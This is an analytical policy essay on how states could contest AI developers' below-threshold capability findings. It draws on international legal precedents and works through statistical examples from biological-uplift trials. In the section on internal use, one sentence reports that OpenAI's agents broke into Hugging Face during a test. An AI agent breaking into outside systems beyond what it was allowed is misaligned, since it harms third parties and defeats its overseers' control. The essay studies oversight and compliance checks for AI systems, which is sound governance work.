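The reviewers should also be free to follow up problems that the state did not raise. WTO panels have less freedom to do this. In a dispute over Japan's testing rules for imported farm products, a panel used its experts' advice to identify a milder measure that the United States, the complainant, had not proposed, and ruled against Japan partly for that reason. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed that part of the ruling because a panel may not make the complainant's case for it. That rule is fair when both sides can see the evidence. But if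 Kenya complains about a missing test and the records reveal a mistake in a different test, Kenya could not have known about the mistake when it complained. The reviewers should be able to consider the mistake after giving the developer a chance to respond.

### If the developer refuses to produce its records

The usual legal response to a refusal to produce evidence is an adverse inference, in which a tribunal concludes that the evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. International courts accept this reasoning but have used it cautiously.

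In the Corfu Channel case, Britain could not prove who had laid the mines that damaged its ships in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice (1949) held that Albania's control of those waters did not shift the burden of proof. But the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because a victim often cannot get direct evidence from another state's territory.

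The Court then relied on facts that outsiders could establish. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, the nearest mine was about 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours within view of Albanian lookout posts. The judges concluded, by eleven votes to five, that Albania must have known about the mines and was therefore responsible. An affected state might similarly combine outside test results, a company's public statements and the scores of similar models.

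Two other parts of the judgment would help developers. The Court required that inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt", a very high standard for a disputed test result. It also drew no conclusion against Britain when Britain withheld, as secret, naval orders the Court had asked for. A government that wanted to protect its AI companies would readily cite that precedent.

Britain had also sent minesweepers into Albanian waters to collect evidence, without Albania's consent. The Court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty and that a right to seize evidence in this way would mostly benefit powerful states. It still relied on what the sweep had found. A government that can't get a developer's records lawfully may be tempted to hack the company. A duty to produce the records would make hacking less tempting, and would also help states that lack the ability to hack.

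In a 1999 WTO case, Brazil believed that Canada's export credit agency had helped an airline buy Canadian regional jets on better than market terms. The panel asked Canada for the terms, and Canada refused outright. It argued that Brazil had not yet made a *prima facie* case, and that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate, although Canada had itself asked for special procedures.

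The Appellate Body rejected both excuses. A panel may need the information to decide whether there is a *prima facie* case, and the government that holds it cannot make that decision for the panel. The Appellate Body also held that an adverse inference is an ordinary conclusion from the facts, including the refusal, and not a punishment.

Brazil still lost on this point. The panel had declined to draw the inference, and the Appellate Body let its conclusion of "not proven" stand, though it remarked that it "might well have concluded" otherwise itself. A tribunal's power to draw an inference does little for a complainant if the tribunal is free not to use it. Under a firmer WTO annex, which covers a different kind of subsidy case, panels "should draw adverse inferences" when a party does not cooperate.

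An AI procedure should adopt the firmer wording and state what reviewers should infer when a record is withheld. The mildest useful inference is that the record does not support the finding. Suppose a company reports that its model failed 40 hacking tests but refuses to show the logs of 30. The reviewers would judge whether the other ten support the finding. They would not need to guess what was in the withheld logs, so the rule would work even if the company's government had ordered the logs kept secret.

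Reviewers should have some independent evidence, such as a high score in an outside test, before drawing the stronger inference that the logs show the model succeeding. In either case, they should first warn the company of the consequences of refusing, as the Appellate Body recommended. If companies often accepted the inference rather than open their records, its consequences would be too mild.

### How closely to review each kind of complaint

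Reviewers could check only the process behind the finding, ask whether the finding was reasonable, or decide the question afresh. A process check takes few resources and needs little secret material, but it misses bad science. A reasonableness review catches gaps in the argument while leaving difficult judgments to the people who ran the tests. A fresh decision is the hardest for a company to manipulate, but it works only if the reviewers are competent enough to make it.

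Suppose 5 of every 100 findings are wrong, and reviewers who decide afresh get one case in ten wrong. They would correct four or five mistakes but overturn nine or ten sound findings. If they heard only cases where someone had raised a plausible doubt, and 30 of every 100 findings in those cases were wrong, they would correct 27 and wrongly overturn only 7. The first result might still be acceptable, since wrongly overturning a finding usually does less damage than wrongly upholding one. But Rost regards the gap in capability between evaluators and the systems they test as real, so the reviewers' mistakes matter.

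The four grounds of complaint need different treatment:

| Ground | What should open the case | What the determining body should then produce | Standard of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke its own protocol | A published rule and a reason to think it ignored the rule | The protocol in force that day and the testing record | Process check, with no deference on what the rule means |
| The evidence does not support the conclusion | A named gap between the tests and the threshold | All results, the effort behind them and the reasons for the cutoffs | Reasonableness |
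| New evidence has appeared | A repeatable result on an identified version of the model | A new test under the same conditions | Fresh decision |
| The threshold is too high | An account of what a model just below it could do | Any estimate of the risk it accepts | Experts check the facts, and governments decide the line |

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is reason enough for reviewers not to defer to a company about the meaning of its own rules.

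The WTO's test of whether the reasoning is coherent and the science respectable is a good start for complaints about the evidence, provided that serious disagreement among experts counts against the finding. New evidence calls for a fresh decision because the company has made no judgment about it to defer to.

If reviewers deferred too much, their reports would describe serious weaknesses in the tests but still uphold the finding. An appeal could make this worse. In the Canadian aircraft case, the appeal judges deferred to a panel whose conclusion they might not have reached themselves. If reviewers deferred to a company and an appeal body deferred to the reviewers, a mistake could stand even though both bodies doubted the result.

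### Choosing the reviewers

A standing panel could start work at once and would learn from each case. But its members could be lobbied, and their technical knowledge would soon be out of date. Experts appointed for a single case can have exactly the right skills, and each side can help choose them, but the Bystroe inquiry showed how slow this process can be. A roster of approved experts is a middle option that keeps current specialists available, although many of them will have worked for developers.

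Arms control offers some evidence in favour of a permanent institution. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the two sides 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. This is only a correlation, but their explanation is sensible: hundreds of countries cannot easily arrange to inspect each other, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

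Recruiting inspectors would be difficult. According to the same study, international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses experienced staff because of a seven-year limit on employment, the study adds. AI inspectors would also have to keep revising their procedures, while chemical inspectors can still largely use those from 1997.

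The best arrangement is probably a small standing panel that manages cases and writes the decisions, with a roster of specialists for the technical work. The panel could pay specialists well for a few weeks without matching a developer's salary all year. The draft treaty lets both states approve the inspectors. This builds trust, but it could also let a government reject every competent candidate, so each side should have only a few vetoes.

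Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid, because outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to allowing such evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Excluding everyone who has ever worked with a developer would remove the conflict but leave few people who understand the tests. These narrower rules would keep more of them:

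- nobody reviews a model they have tested, or a developer that has recently paid them or a close rival of that developer
- a common fund pays the reviewers
- developers must give every accredited evaluator the same access, and cannot withdraw it after a critical report

Government institutes depend less on developers for money, but they answer to governments. Rost notes that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments in the international network of safety institutes, and that the British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so American officials would often be reviewing American companies. The proposals they survey include having institutes recognise each other's results and creating regional institutes for states that lack one.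 A regional institute for East Africa could nominate people to the roster or help Kenya write its complaint, but not both in the same case.

Access to dangerous or secret material should depend on what a reviewer needs to see. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal in which private auditors run lower-risk tests using ordinary access to a model, while public auditors with security clearances examine its inner workings and the most critical risks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests confidential computing, in which a developer and an evaluator run code that both have checked, and each learns only the final result. The Board warns that this may not keep out every government's hackers, and also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. The complaining state should get a reasoned decision and a summary. One cleared expert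 of its choice could read the rest in a secure room, so that the state would not have to rely entirely on the reviewers' account.

The safeguards would not be working if former employees of a few developers kept filling most of the seats, or if evaluators started losing access after critical reports.

### Complaints that aim to delay a rival or obtain secrets

If any member state may complain, the United States could contest a finding about a Chinese model just to slow its release, and China could do the same to an American one. Limiting complaints to states that don't develop models would exclude the most obvious abusers, but they could ask friendly governments to file instead. A state might also complain to learn how a competitor tests and builds its models.

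One way to limit abuse is a cap, such as the 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country that the draft treaty allows. Such caps are political choices. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three nuclear inspections a year in 1963 while Washington asked for seven, and neither number came from a technical expert. If the inspected country hosts many of the developers, the rest of the world would be competing for the same 20 inspections, and a few trivial requests could crowd out a serious one. Limiting how many cases each complainant may have open at once would be safer.

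A vote can also screen out abusive complaints. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless governments vote to stop it, while the draft treaty requires a vote to start one. The Convention's rule is better for a state with few allies, because other governments have to act openly to block an inspection. Having the reviewers dismiss weak complaints and give written reasons would be better still, because they have no trade deals to protect.

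The hardest objection to answer is that any filter strong enough to stop abuse will also stop poor complainants. This is true of filters that work by raising costs. Suppose that delaying a rival's model for a month is worth $100 million to a company, and that a complaint costs $1 million to prepare. The company's government would pay, but a small country's health ministry could not afford to. A higher fee would make this worse, because it would exclude the ministry long before it deterred the company.

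But other rules can reduce what an abuser gains. If the detailed records go to the reviewers rather than the complaining government, a state learns few secrets by filing. If the reviewers can dismiss a baseless complaint within days, it causes little delay. Neither rule burdens an honest complainant much. Penalties should apply only to a state that knowingly submits false evidence, and should depend on its ability to pay. A state that raises a reasonable doubt but turns out to be wrong should face no penalty.

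The objection is still partly valid, because many governments lack the expertise to state a plausible doubt. An AI secretariat could help them as the Inspection Panel helps villagers. It could, for example, turn a health ministry's worry into a specific question about a test.

The outcomes of complaints would show whether that help was enough. Suppose the reviewers dismissed 80% of poor states' complaints at the start and 40% of rich states', but the poor states' remaining complaints succeeded twice as often as the rich states'. The reviewers would then probably be dismissing sound complaints from poor states.

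## Deciding what happens to the model during and after a complaint

Reviewers would need weeks to decide even a simple complaint, and by then millions of people might be using the model. An AI procedure would therefore need interim measures, which are orders that apply while a complaint is undecided, and remedies for complaints that succeed. International courts have made similar choices when states disputed whether a neighbour's project was safe. In three such cases between 2001 and 2010 they refused to stop the project, but in one the tribunal ordered a joint study that led to a settlement.

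### What a complaint should do to a release

While the reviewers work, a complaint could affect the model in one of four ways:

| Rule | Cost if the finding was right | Cost if the finding was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension of release | Every complaint, however weak, delays a useful model | Almost none |
| Suspension by order | Delay only where the reviewers see a serious doubt | Extra risk until the reviewers act |
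| Release with added safeguards | More refused requests and more monitoring | Whatever risk the safeguards miss |
| No effect | None | The full extra risk for as long as the case lasts |

Automatic suspension would let any government delay a rival's model by filing a complaint. If a complaint had no effect, a company could carry on until the case hardly mattered, as Ukraine did on the Danube.

Suspending a model that people already use is disruptive, and it takes the model away from defenders as well as attackers. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June.

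This hypothetical example illustrates when each rule makes sense. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a finding is wrong, and that a wrong finding would cause an average of $5 billion in damage while the case lasted. Doing nothing would have an expected cost of $500 million. Suspending the release would cost users and the company $200 million. Safeguards that cost $20 million and remove 80% of the extra risk would bring the total expected cost down to $120 million, so they are the best option. If the average damage were $20 billion, the safeguards would leave $400 million of expected harm, which is more than the cost of a suspension, so the reviewers should suspend the release.

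A sensible default would be to require the safeguards that the disputed threshold calls for as soon as a state has shown a plausible doubt, and to let the reviewers order a suspension if the possible harm is very large. OpenAI did much the same when it treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution. If a company has not built those safeguards yet, or if its threshold calls for a halt, the reviewers must choose between suspending the model and leaving it alone.

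### MOX Plant, Land Reclamation and Pulp Mills

In October 2001 the United Kingdom authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The plant was due to start around 20 December, but the arbitrators would not be in place until about February. On 9 November Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to suspend the authorisation in the meantime.

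The ITLOS order in *The MOX Plant Case* (2001) sets out both arguments. Ireland said starting the plant was close to irreversible, and that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that no harm would follow. The United Kingdom called the risk "infinitesimally small" and said Ireland had offered no proof of serious harm, but conceded that closing the plant later would be technically and financially difficult.

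On 3 December the tribunal refused the suspension because it found that the situation was not urgent enough to need Ireland's measures in the short time before the arbitrators took over. It did not decide whether the plant was safe. By then the United Kingdom had promised that the plant would cause no extra nuclear shipments by sea and that no fuel would be exported from it before October 2002. The tribunal put these promises on record. Although Ireland had not requested it, the tribunal also ordered the two governments to exchange information about the plant's effects, monitor the risks and work out ways to prevent pollution.

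The arbitrators never ruled on the plant's safety. They suspended the case in 2003 because of doubts about whether it belonged in the EU's courts, and in 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that Ireland should not have brought it. The plant operated until 2011, when the British authorities announced that it would close for commercial reasons.

If AI reviewers copied the tribunal's urgency test, affected states would nearly always lose, because a catastrophe in any particular nine weeks is unlikely even if a below-threshold finding is badly wrong. It would be better for reviewers to ask whether the company might do something irreversible during the case, such as publishing the model's weights. The tribunal's use of promises is worth copying, however. A company might readily promise not to publish weights for two months, and the reviewers could hold it to that.

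Malaysia got more from the same tribunal in 2003. Singapore was extending its coast into the narrow straits between the two countries, and Malaysia wanted the work stopped. The tribunal did not stop it, but held that harm to the marine environment could not be excluded. It told the two governments to appoint a group of independent experts to study the effects within a year and give an early report on one disputed area. In the meantime, it ordered Singapore not to build in ways that might irreparably damage Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment. Singapore had already promised not to take any irreversible step towards building a stone wall around the disputed area during the study.

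The experts reported in November 2004, and the governments settled the following April. Singapore agreed to change the shape of the new shoreline and paid 374,400 ringgit, about $100,000, for losses to Malaysian fishermen.

Both orders required the governments to cooperate, but only Singapore and Malaysia had to give independent experts a defined question and a deadline. That requirement probably helped, though two cases cannot prove it. It also helped that Singapore had not finished its shoreline and could still redraw it. Reviewers of AI findings could order a joint study too, but a year would be far too long. They might instead give experts chosen by both sides four weeks to repeat one disputed test.

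Argentina's case against Uruguay went worst for the complaining state. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms their border without first giving Argentina the notice and consultation that a 1975 treaty required. In July 2006 the International Court of Justice refused, by 14 votes to 1, to halt construction, because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage. The Court added that Uruguay was building at its own risk and could not rely on the construction as a *fait accompli*. One company gave up its site, but the other opened its mill in November 2007.

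In April 2010 the Court held that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river in breach of the treaty. It also held that a precautionary approach does not shift the burden of proof to the state behind the project. The Court considered its declaration of the procedural breach a sufficient remedy and refused to order the mill dismantled. Later that year the two governments agreed to monitor the mill jointly.

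The refusal is defensible for a mill, since demolishing a working factory is a drastic response to missing paperwork. If a company skips a required test on a model, the reviewers could choose a much less drastic remedy, suspending the below-threshold finding and applying the threshold's safeguards until the company runs the test.

These courts ruled fairly quickly on requests for interim measures. ITLOS took 24 days to decide Ireland's request and 33 to decide Malaysia's, while the International Court of Justice took 70 to decide Argentina's. An AI panel could probably decide in two weeks, because the question would be narrower and its specialists would already be on a roster.

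### When a suspension comes too late

A suspension does little once a developer has published a model's weights. Governments can order the developer and the large hosting companies to stop offering the model, but anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it, pass it on and strip out its safeguards. Publishing weights is clearly almost irreversible, which was debatable when Ireland said it about starting the plant.

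Automatic suspension is therefore easier to defend for a release of weights than for a model that stays on the company's own computers. A needless delay does similar harm in both cases, but a mistake does more harm when weights are released, because a company that finds a hosted model was over the threshold can add safeguards the same day. A procedure could require companies to announce a release of weights several weeks ahead and to hold it if a state raises a plausible doubt in that time.

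A model used only inside the company may still cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so an order against selling the model would not have prevented the break-in. A company can also use an unreleased model to build its successor, or lose the model's weights to thieves.

An order to suspend a model would have to cover internal use, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's pause on some of its internal work with Astra in August 2026 suggests that a company can obey such an order. Checking compliance would require someone inside the company. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as an employee. If these evaluators could report to the reviewers as well as to the company, they could confirm that a suspended model was idle.

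### The 60 to 90 day wait as a window for objections

Amodei's essay outlines a possible law for frontier AI companies that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. Other states could also use this period to contest findings, though Amodei does not propose this.

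Sixty days would be tight, because states might have three weeks to object and reviewers one week to dismiss weak objections, leaving about a month for new tests and a decision. Ninety days would allow a second round of tests if the first results were unclear.

The wait would need three changes to work as a window for objections:

- It restricts only the use of the model in AI research, so a company could sell the model to the public from the first day. A state worried about biological weapons would need the wait to cover release as well.
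- It applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and somebody has to decide which models those are. If the company decides, a mistaken low estimate would remove the wait along with the safeguards.
- The company would have to send its assessment to other states when the wait begins.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland wants a longer wait. Still, they suggest that a window of this length would be a real but bearable burden for companies.

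Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reports being nearly speechless at how inadequate the offer is. The delay would indeed do little to slow self-improvement. Fourteen days might be enough for a well-prepared state to file an objection, but not for anyone to test it.

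Anthropic has also shown that it can hold up a project for longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay, which Lifland puts at six weeks for one large training run. Because other research continued, Lifland estimates from a model that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. If staff can work on something else, delaying one model may set a company back by less than the length of the delay.

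### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

If the complaint succeeds, the reviewers need a choice of remedies:

| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The company has not explained how its evidence supports the finding | It can publish poor reasons and carry on |
| New assessment | It skipped a test, or new evidence has appeared | The model may stay in use for weeks |
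| Corrected finding | The evidence does not rule out that the model has reached the threshold | It changes only what the company's own policy attaches to the threshold |
| Required safeguards | The model is over the line, but protection can reduce the risk enough | The company must maintain them |
| Withdrawal | No available safeguard is good enough | Users lose the model, and published weights remain |
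| Loss of market access | The company or its government refuses to comply | It also hurts the countries that impose it |

The weaker remedies would probably produce most of the procedure's effect. A company that had to defend its choice of tests in writing might add another. Published reasons would also help the next state that doubted a similar finding.

Because companies write their own thresholds, a company that lost a complaint could undo the effect of a corrected finding by rewriting the threshold so that the model fell below it again. The reviewers should therefore apply the safeguards that the policy required on the day of the original finding, even if the company has since changed the policy.

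The reviewers should begin with the mildest remedy that would fix the fault, and set a deadline. If the company misses it, the next remedy should follow without a new complaint. The strongest remedies must also outweigh whatever is gained by disobeying. Otherwise they may be ignored, as when the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite years of retaliatory tariffs.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

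A small state cannot make loss of market access a credible threat by itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states do this together by creating an International AI Organization that certifies countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the international safety rules and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

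The idea comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. If a country falls short, the Administration can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

Each country would supervise its own companies, so a developer's secrets could stay in its home country. A country without the experts to do this could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it. Trager and colleagues would give board seats to both states with frontier developers and states without them. They warn that some states may try to use the monitoring to obtain technology.

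Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave that effort to others. Trager and colleagues suggest a clever solution, which is to require countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. Restrictions would then apply automatically, and the effort would fall on anyone who wanted to prevent them. They acknowledge that if one important country left, it could start a cascade that weakened or ended the system.

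Certification would not settle an affected state's complaint, because a country can supervise its companies well in general and still let a wrong finding through. But a country's response to complaints could affect its certification. The United States, for example, could lose its certificate if its regulators repeatedly failed to make companies carry out the reviewers' remedies.

Finding enough countries with economic weight is harder. An import ban needs the support of large markets such as the EU and Japan. Most non-developer states also have no chips to withhold, although the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

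Nobody has created the organisation. The United States briefly planned to attach conditions to other countries' access to advanced chips, but it withdrew the rule in May 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the rule as a sign that governments are willing to trade market access for verifiable compliance. It proposes building the verification into the chips, and describes adoption as a bigger obstacle than the technology. However, the withdrawn rule is a weak precedent for affected states because the United States would have judged other countries without being judged itself.

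American politics have since moved away from certification. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But Stanciuc reported that the countries that signed the September Call asked for work on an international body. Trager and colleagues thought a small group might have to start and let others join later, which now looks like the only realistic route.

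### Who may overrule the reviewers

Reviewers are unelected and can be wrong. A decision to withdraw a model could affect hundreds of millions of people, so governments will want some power to overrule it. The danger is that they will do so without explaining in detail why, as the IFC's board did in June 2026 when it rejected its ombudsman's central finding.

Existing procedures make it difficult to overturn a finding or stop an inspection. Under the Espoo Convention, nobody can challenge an inquiry commission's opinion on the facts. WTO members can reject a panel's report only if all of them agree, including the government that won. Stopping a chemical weapons inspection requires the votes of three-quarters of the Executive Council.

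An AI procedure could combine these rules by treating the facts and the remedy separately. Governments could not change a finding that the evidence does not rule out a dangerous ability. If a company believed the reviewers had made a factual mistake, it could ask a second panel of experts to look at that point within a fixed time, but the company's own directors would have no say.

Governments could soften or lift the remedy, since that decision depends on how much risk is worth accepting. Three-quarters of the states on a council would have to agree, not counting the complaining state and the developer's home state. On a council of 15, that would be 10 of the remaining 13. They would have to publish their reasons within two weeks, including how much extra risk they were accepting and which countries would bear it. Until then the remedy would stay in force.

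Amodei wants something similar in domestic law. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says the US government should be able to block dangerous models, but only through a process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The same protection should apply to a decision to let a dangerous model back onto the market.

With 13 states voting, any four could keep an American model off the market by refusing to lift the remedy, and the United States would probably not join a system that allowed this. It might insist on a veto, which the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would give it. A duty to give reasons would then matter even more, because a government that kept a model in use against the experts' finding would have to publish its grounds and so at least take responsibility for what followed.

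### Checking that the company has complied

In the MOX case, the tribunal gave both governments two weeks to report on what they had done and authorised its president to ask for more. An AI company could file a similar report, with the hash of the model it is running and a description of the new safeguards. But the company would be assessing itself, as it did in its original finding, so someone else should check the report.

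One check would not be enough, because a company can switch a safeguard off in minutes. The reviewers' staff could send dangerous requests to the public version of the model at random times, which costs little and requires no permission. Embedded evaluators could watch internal use. At the World Bank, the board decides case by case whether anyone checks an action plan, but for AI the checks should be automatic.

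An order against one model should also cover any later model from the same company that does at least as well on the disputed tests, until the company shows that the new model is below the threshold or has adequate safeguards. Otherwise, the company could obey the order and release a slightly different version the next month.

Some failures will come from a lack of skill. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Civil Aviation Organization arranged training by experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States after a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan's aviation oversight. A country with one small AI developer and no experienced regulator might need similar help before anyone restricts its trade.

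## A complaint worked through with numbers

This complaint, the trial and its results are invented. A developer sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate on a hazardous laboratory task, which it tests with a harmless substitute. It recruits 80 people with little training and splits them at random into two groups of 40. In the group with only the internet, 10 people succeed, and in the group that also has the model, 16 do. Because the second group's success rate is only 1.6 times the first's, the developer declares the model below the threshold and releases it.

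Kenya files a complaint that week. It accepts that the developer ran the trial honestly but argues that 80 people are too few to tell a ratio of 1.6 from a ratio of 2. Kenya needs only the four published numbers to make this argument, so a small health ministry could write the complaint. The doubt is plausible, so the reviewers open the case.

### What 40 people in each group can show

If the developer repeated the trial with different people, it would get a somewhat different ratio by chance. Statisticians usually work out the likely size of that difference with logarithms:

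1. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.470.
2. The standard error of that figure, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is √(1/16 − 1/40 + 1/10 − 1/40) = √0.1125 = 0.335.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (0.657) each way, from −0.187 to 1.127.
4. Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from a ratio of 0.83 to a ratio of 3.09.

The results are therefore consistent with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that triples their success. The interval includes 2, so Kenya is right that the trial does not rule out a doubling. If the true ratio were exactly 2, a trial of this size would still give a ratio of 1.6 or less about a quarter of the time.

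More people would narrow the interval. With *n* people in each group and the same success rates, the standard error is √(4.5/*n*). The upper end of the interval is below 2 only if 1.96 standard errors are less than 0.223, the difference between the logarithms of 2 and 1.6. That takes 348 people per group, or 696 in all.

The developer could fairly reply that only the upper end of the interval matters, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would be enough, and that would need 245 people per group. But both figures assume that the larger trial again comes out at 1.6. If 1.6 is the true ratio, the result will be higher by chance about half the time, and a trial of 348 per group will then fail to exclude 2. To have a 95% chance of excluding 2, the developer would need about 1,175 people per group.

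A model further below the threshold is much easier to clear. If the assisted group's success rate were 30% instead of 40%, the ratio would be 1.2 and 79 people per group would be enough.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a missed danger as a more serious mistake than a false alarm when planning such trials. It also says that if a trial finds no significant effect, researchers should test whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand, rather than just report "no significant difference". Published trials have often been too small for this test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. RAND found no significant difference, but with so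 few teams it could easily have missed one.

### How the reviewers would rule

The developer's protocol could put the rule in either of two ways. It could treat the model as over the line only if a trial shows a doubling, or treat it as below the line only if a trial rules a doubling out. The wording affects the ruling more than the standard of review does:

| Standard of review | If the protocol asks for proof of a doubling | If the protocol asks for proof that there is none |
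|---|---|---|
| Process check | Finding stands: the developer ran the trial and applied its rule | Finding falls: the interval reaches 3.09 |
| Reasonableness | Finding stands, but only as "no doubling shown" | Finding falls: "below 2" does not follow from the results |
| Fresh decision | Reviewers weigh all the evidence and may order a larger trial | Finding falls unless other evidence closes the gap |

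In a trial this small, the side with the burden of proof will nearly always lose. Suppose the unaided group again has 10 successes out of 40. To show with 95% confidence that the model at least doubles the success rate, at least 35 of the 40 assisted novices would have to succeed. To rule out a doubling, at most 9 could succeed, which is fewer than in the unaided group. Any result from 10 to 34 would neither establish a doubling nor rule one out. A developer whose protocol requires proof of a doubling therefore has a reason to keep its trials small.

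Gupta and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Amazon, argue that researchers should fix the thresholds and the decision rule before a trial starts. In their own study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning, plans written with the model's help sometimes earned expert-level ratings for instruction across these fields, but the researchers confirmed a material increase in ability only in the radiological field. If they had chosen their rule after seeing the results, they could have reported either a widespread danger or a narrow one.

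Suppose the developer's protocol refers only to "a doubling of success" and does not mention proof. Under the two-stage burden of proof, the developer must now show that its records reasonably rule out a doubling. It offers the trial and interviews with experts who were reassuring but did not measure success rates. The reviewers replace "below the line" with "not shown to be below the line" and order the developer to apply the threshold's safeguards until it produces better evidence. They do not find that the model doubles success, and 1.6 is still the best estimate.

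The developer's most serious objection is that hardly any company runs trials with hundreds of people, so this ruling would put many harmless models under strict safeguards. This is a real problem, but the developer could reduce it by pooling several trials, or by grading how close each person came to success instead of recording only a pass or a fail. Anthropic's trials show that graded scores can add useful information but can also hide some.

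### Two trials by Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in the system card for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
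|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and significantly higher at 5 or more. Opus 4 came in under 2.8, so Anthropic could have declared it below the threshold, as the invented developer did. Instead, it concluded that the result was too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released Opus 4 with stronger protections. It judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold, although the trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one.

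The margins in the table support both decisions if they are standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores varied. With nine people in each group, the 95% interval for Opus 4 would then run from about 1.8 to 3.6, and the one for Sonnet 4 would end at about 2.5. If the margins are standard errors, both intervals would extend well past 2.8, and Anthropic would have needed its other tests to clear Sonnet 4. An affected state should therefore ask what the margins mean before it argues anything else.

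On the first reading, nine graded plans per group give a narrower interval than 40 pass-or-fail results. But the two kinds of score measure different things. Everyone in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical mistake, so a strict pass-or-fail count might have recorded no successes in any group, leaving no ratio to compare with the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a related case, in which some people succeed with the model but nobody succeeds without it. The ratio is then infinite, which they would treat as a sign of a new ability that needs the closest scrutiny.

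Anthropic reported a different kind of trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six used only the internet, and 12 also used the model. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 mistakes notable. The 12 who used the model averaged 4.3 mistakes, and the best of them made two.

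Twelve people is a small sample, but none of them reached the benchmark, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. A state would do better to ask whether 1.8 was the right benchmark, since a team of attackers could correct a few mistakes that one biologist working alone had missed.

### The World Bank's calendar

Kenya's complaint is simple, but under the World Bank's time limits it would still take most of a year:

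| Step | World Bank limit | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Management replies with evidence | 21 business days | 4.2 |
| Panel recommends for or against an investigation | 21 business days | 4.2 |
| The parties decide whether to try mediation | 30 business days | 6 |
| Panel investigates | About 6 months | 26 |
| Management responds to the findings | 6 weeks | 6 |
| **Total** | | **About 46** |

The six months come from the Inspection Panel's *Panel Process*, which counts from the publication of an investigation plan. The total excludes the time for registering the complaint, authorising the investigation and writing that plan. Adding these steps could bring it to about 57 weeks. The total also excludes the board's final decision and any mediation.

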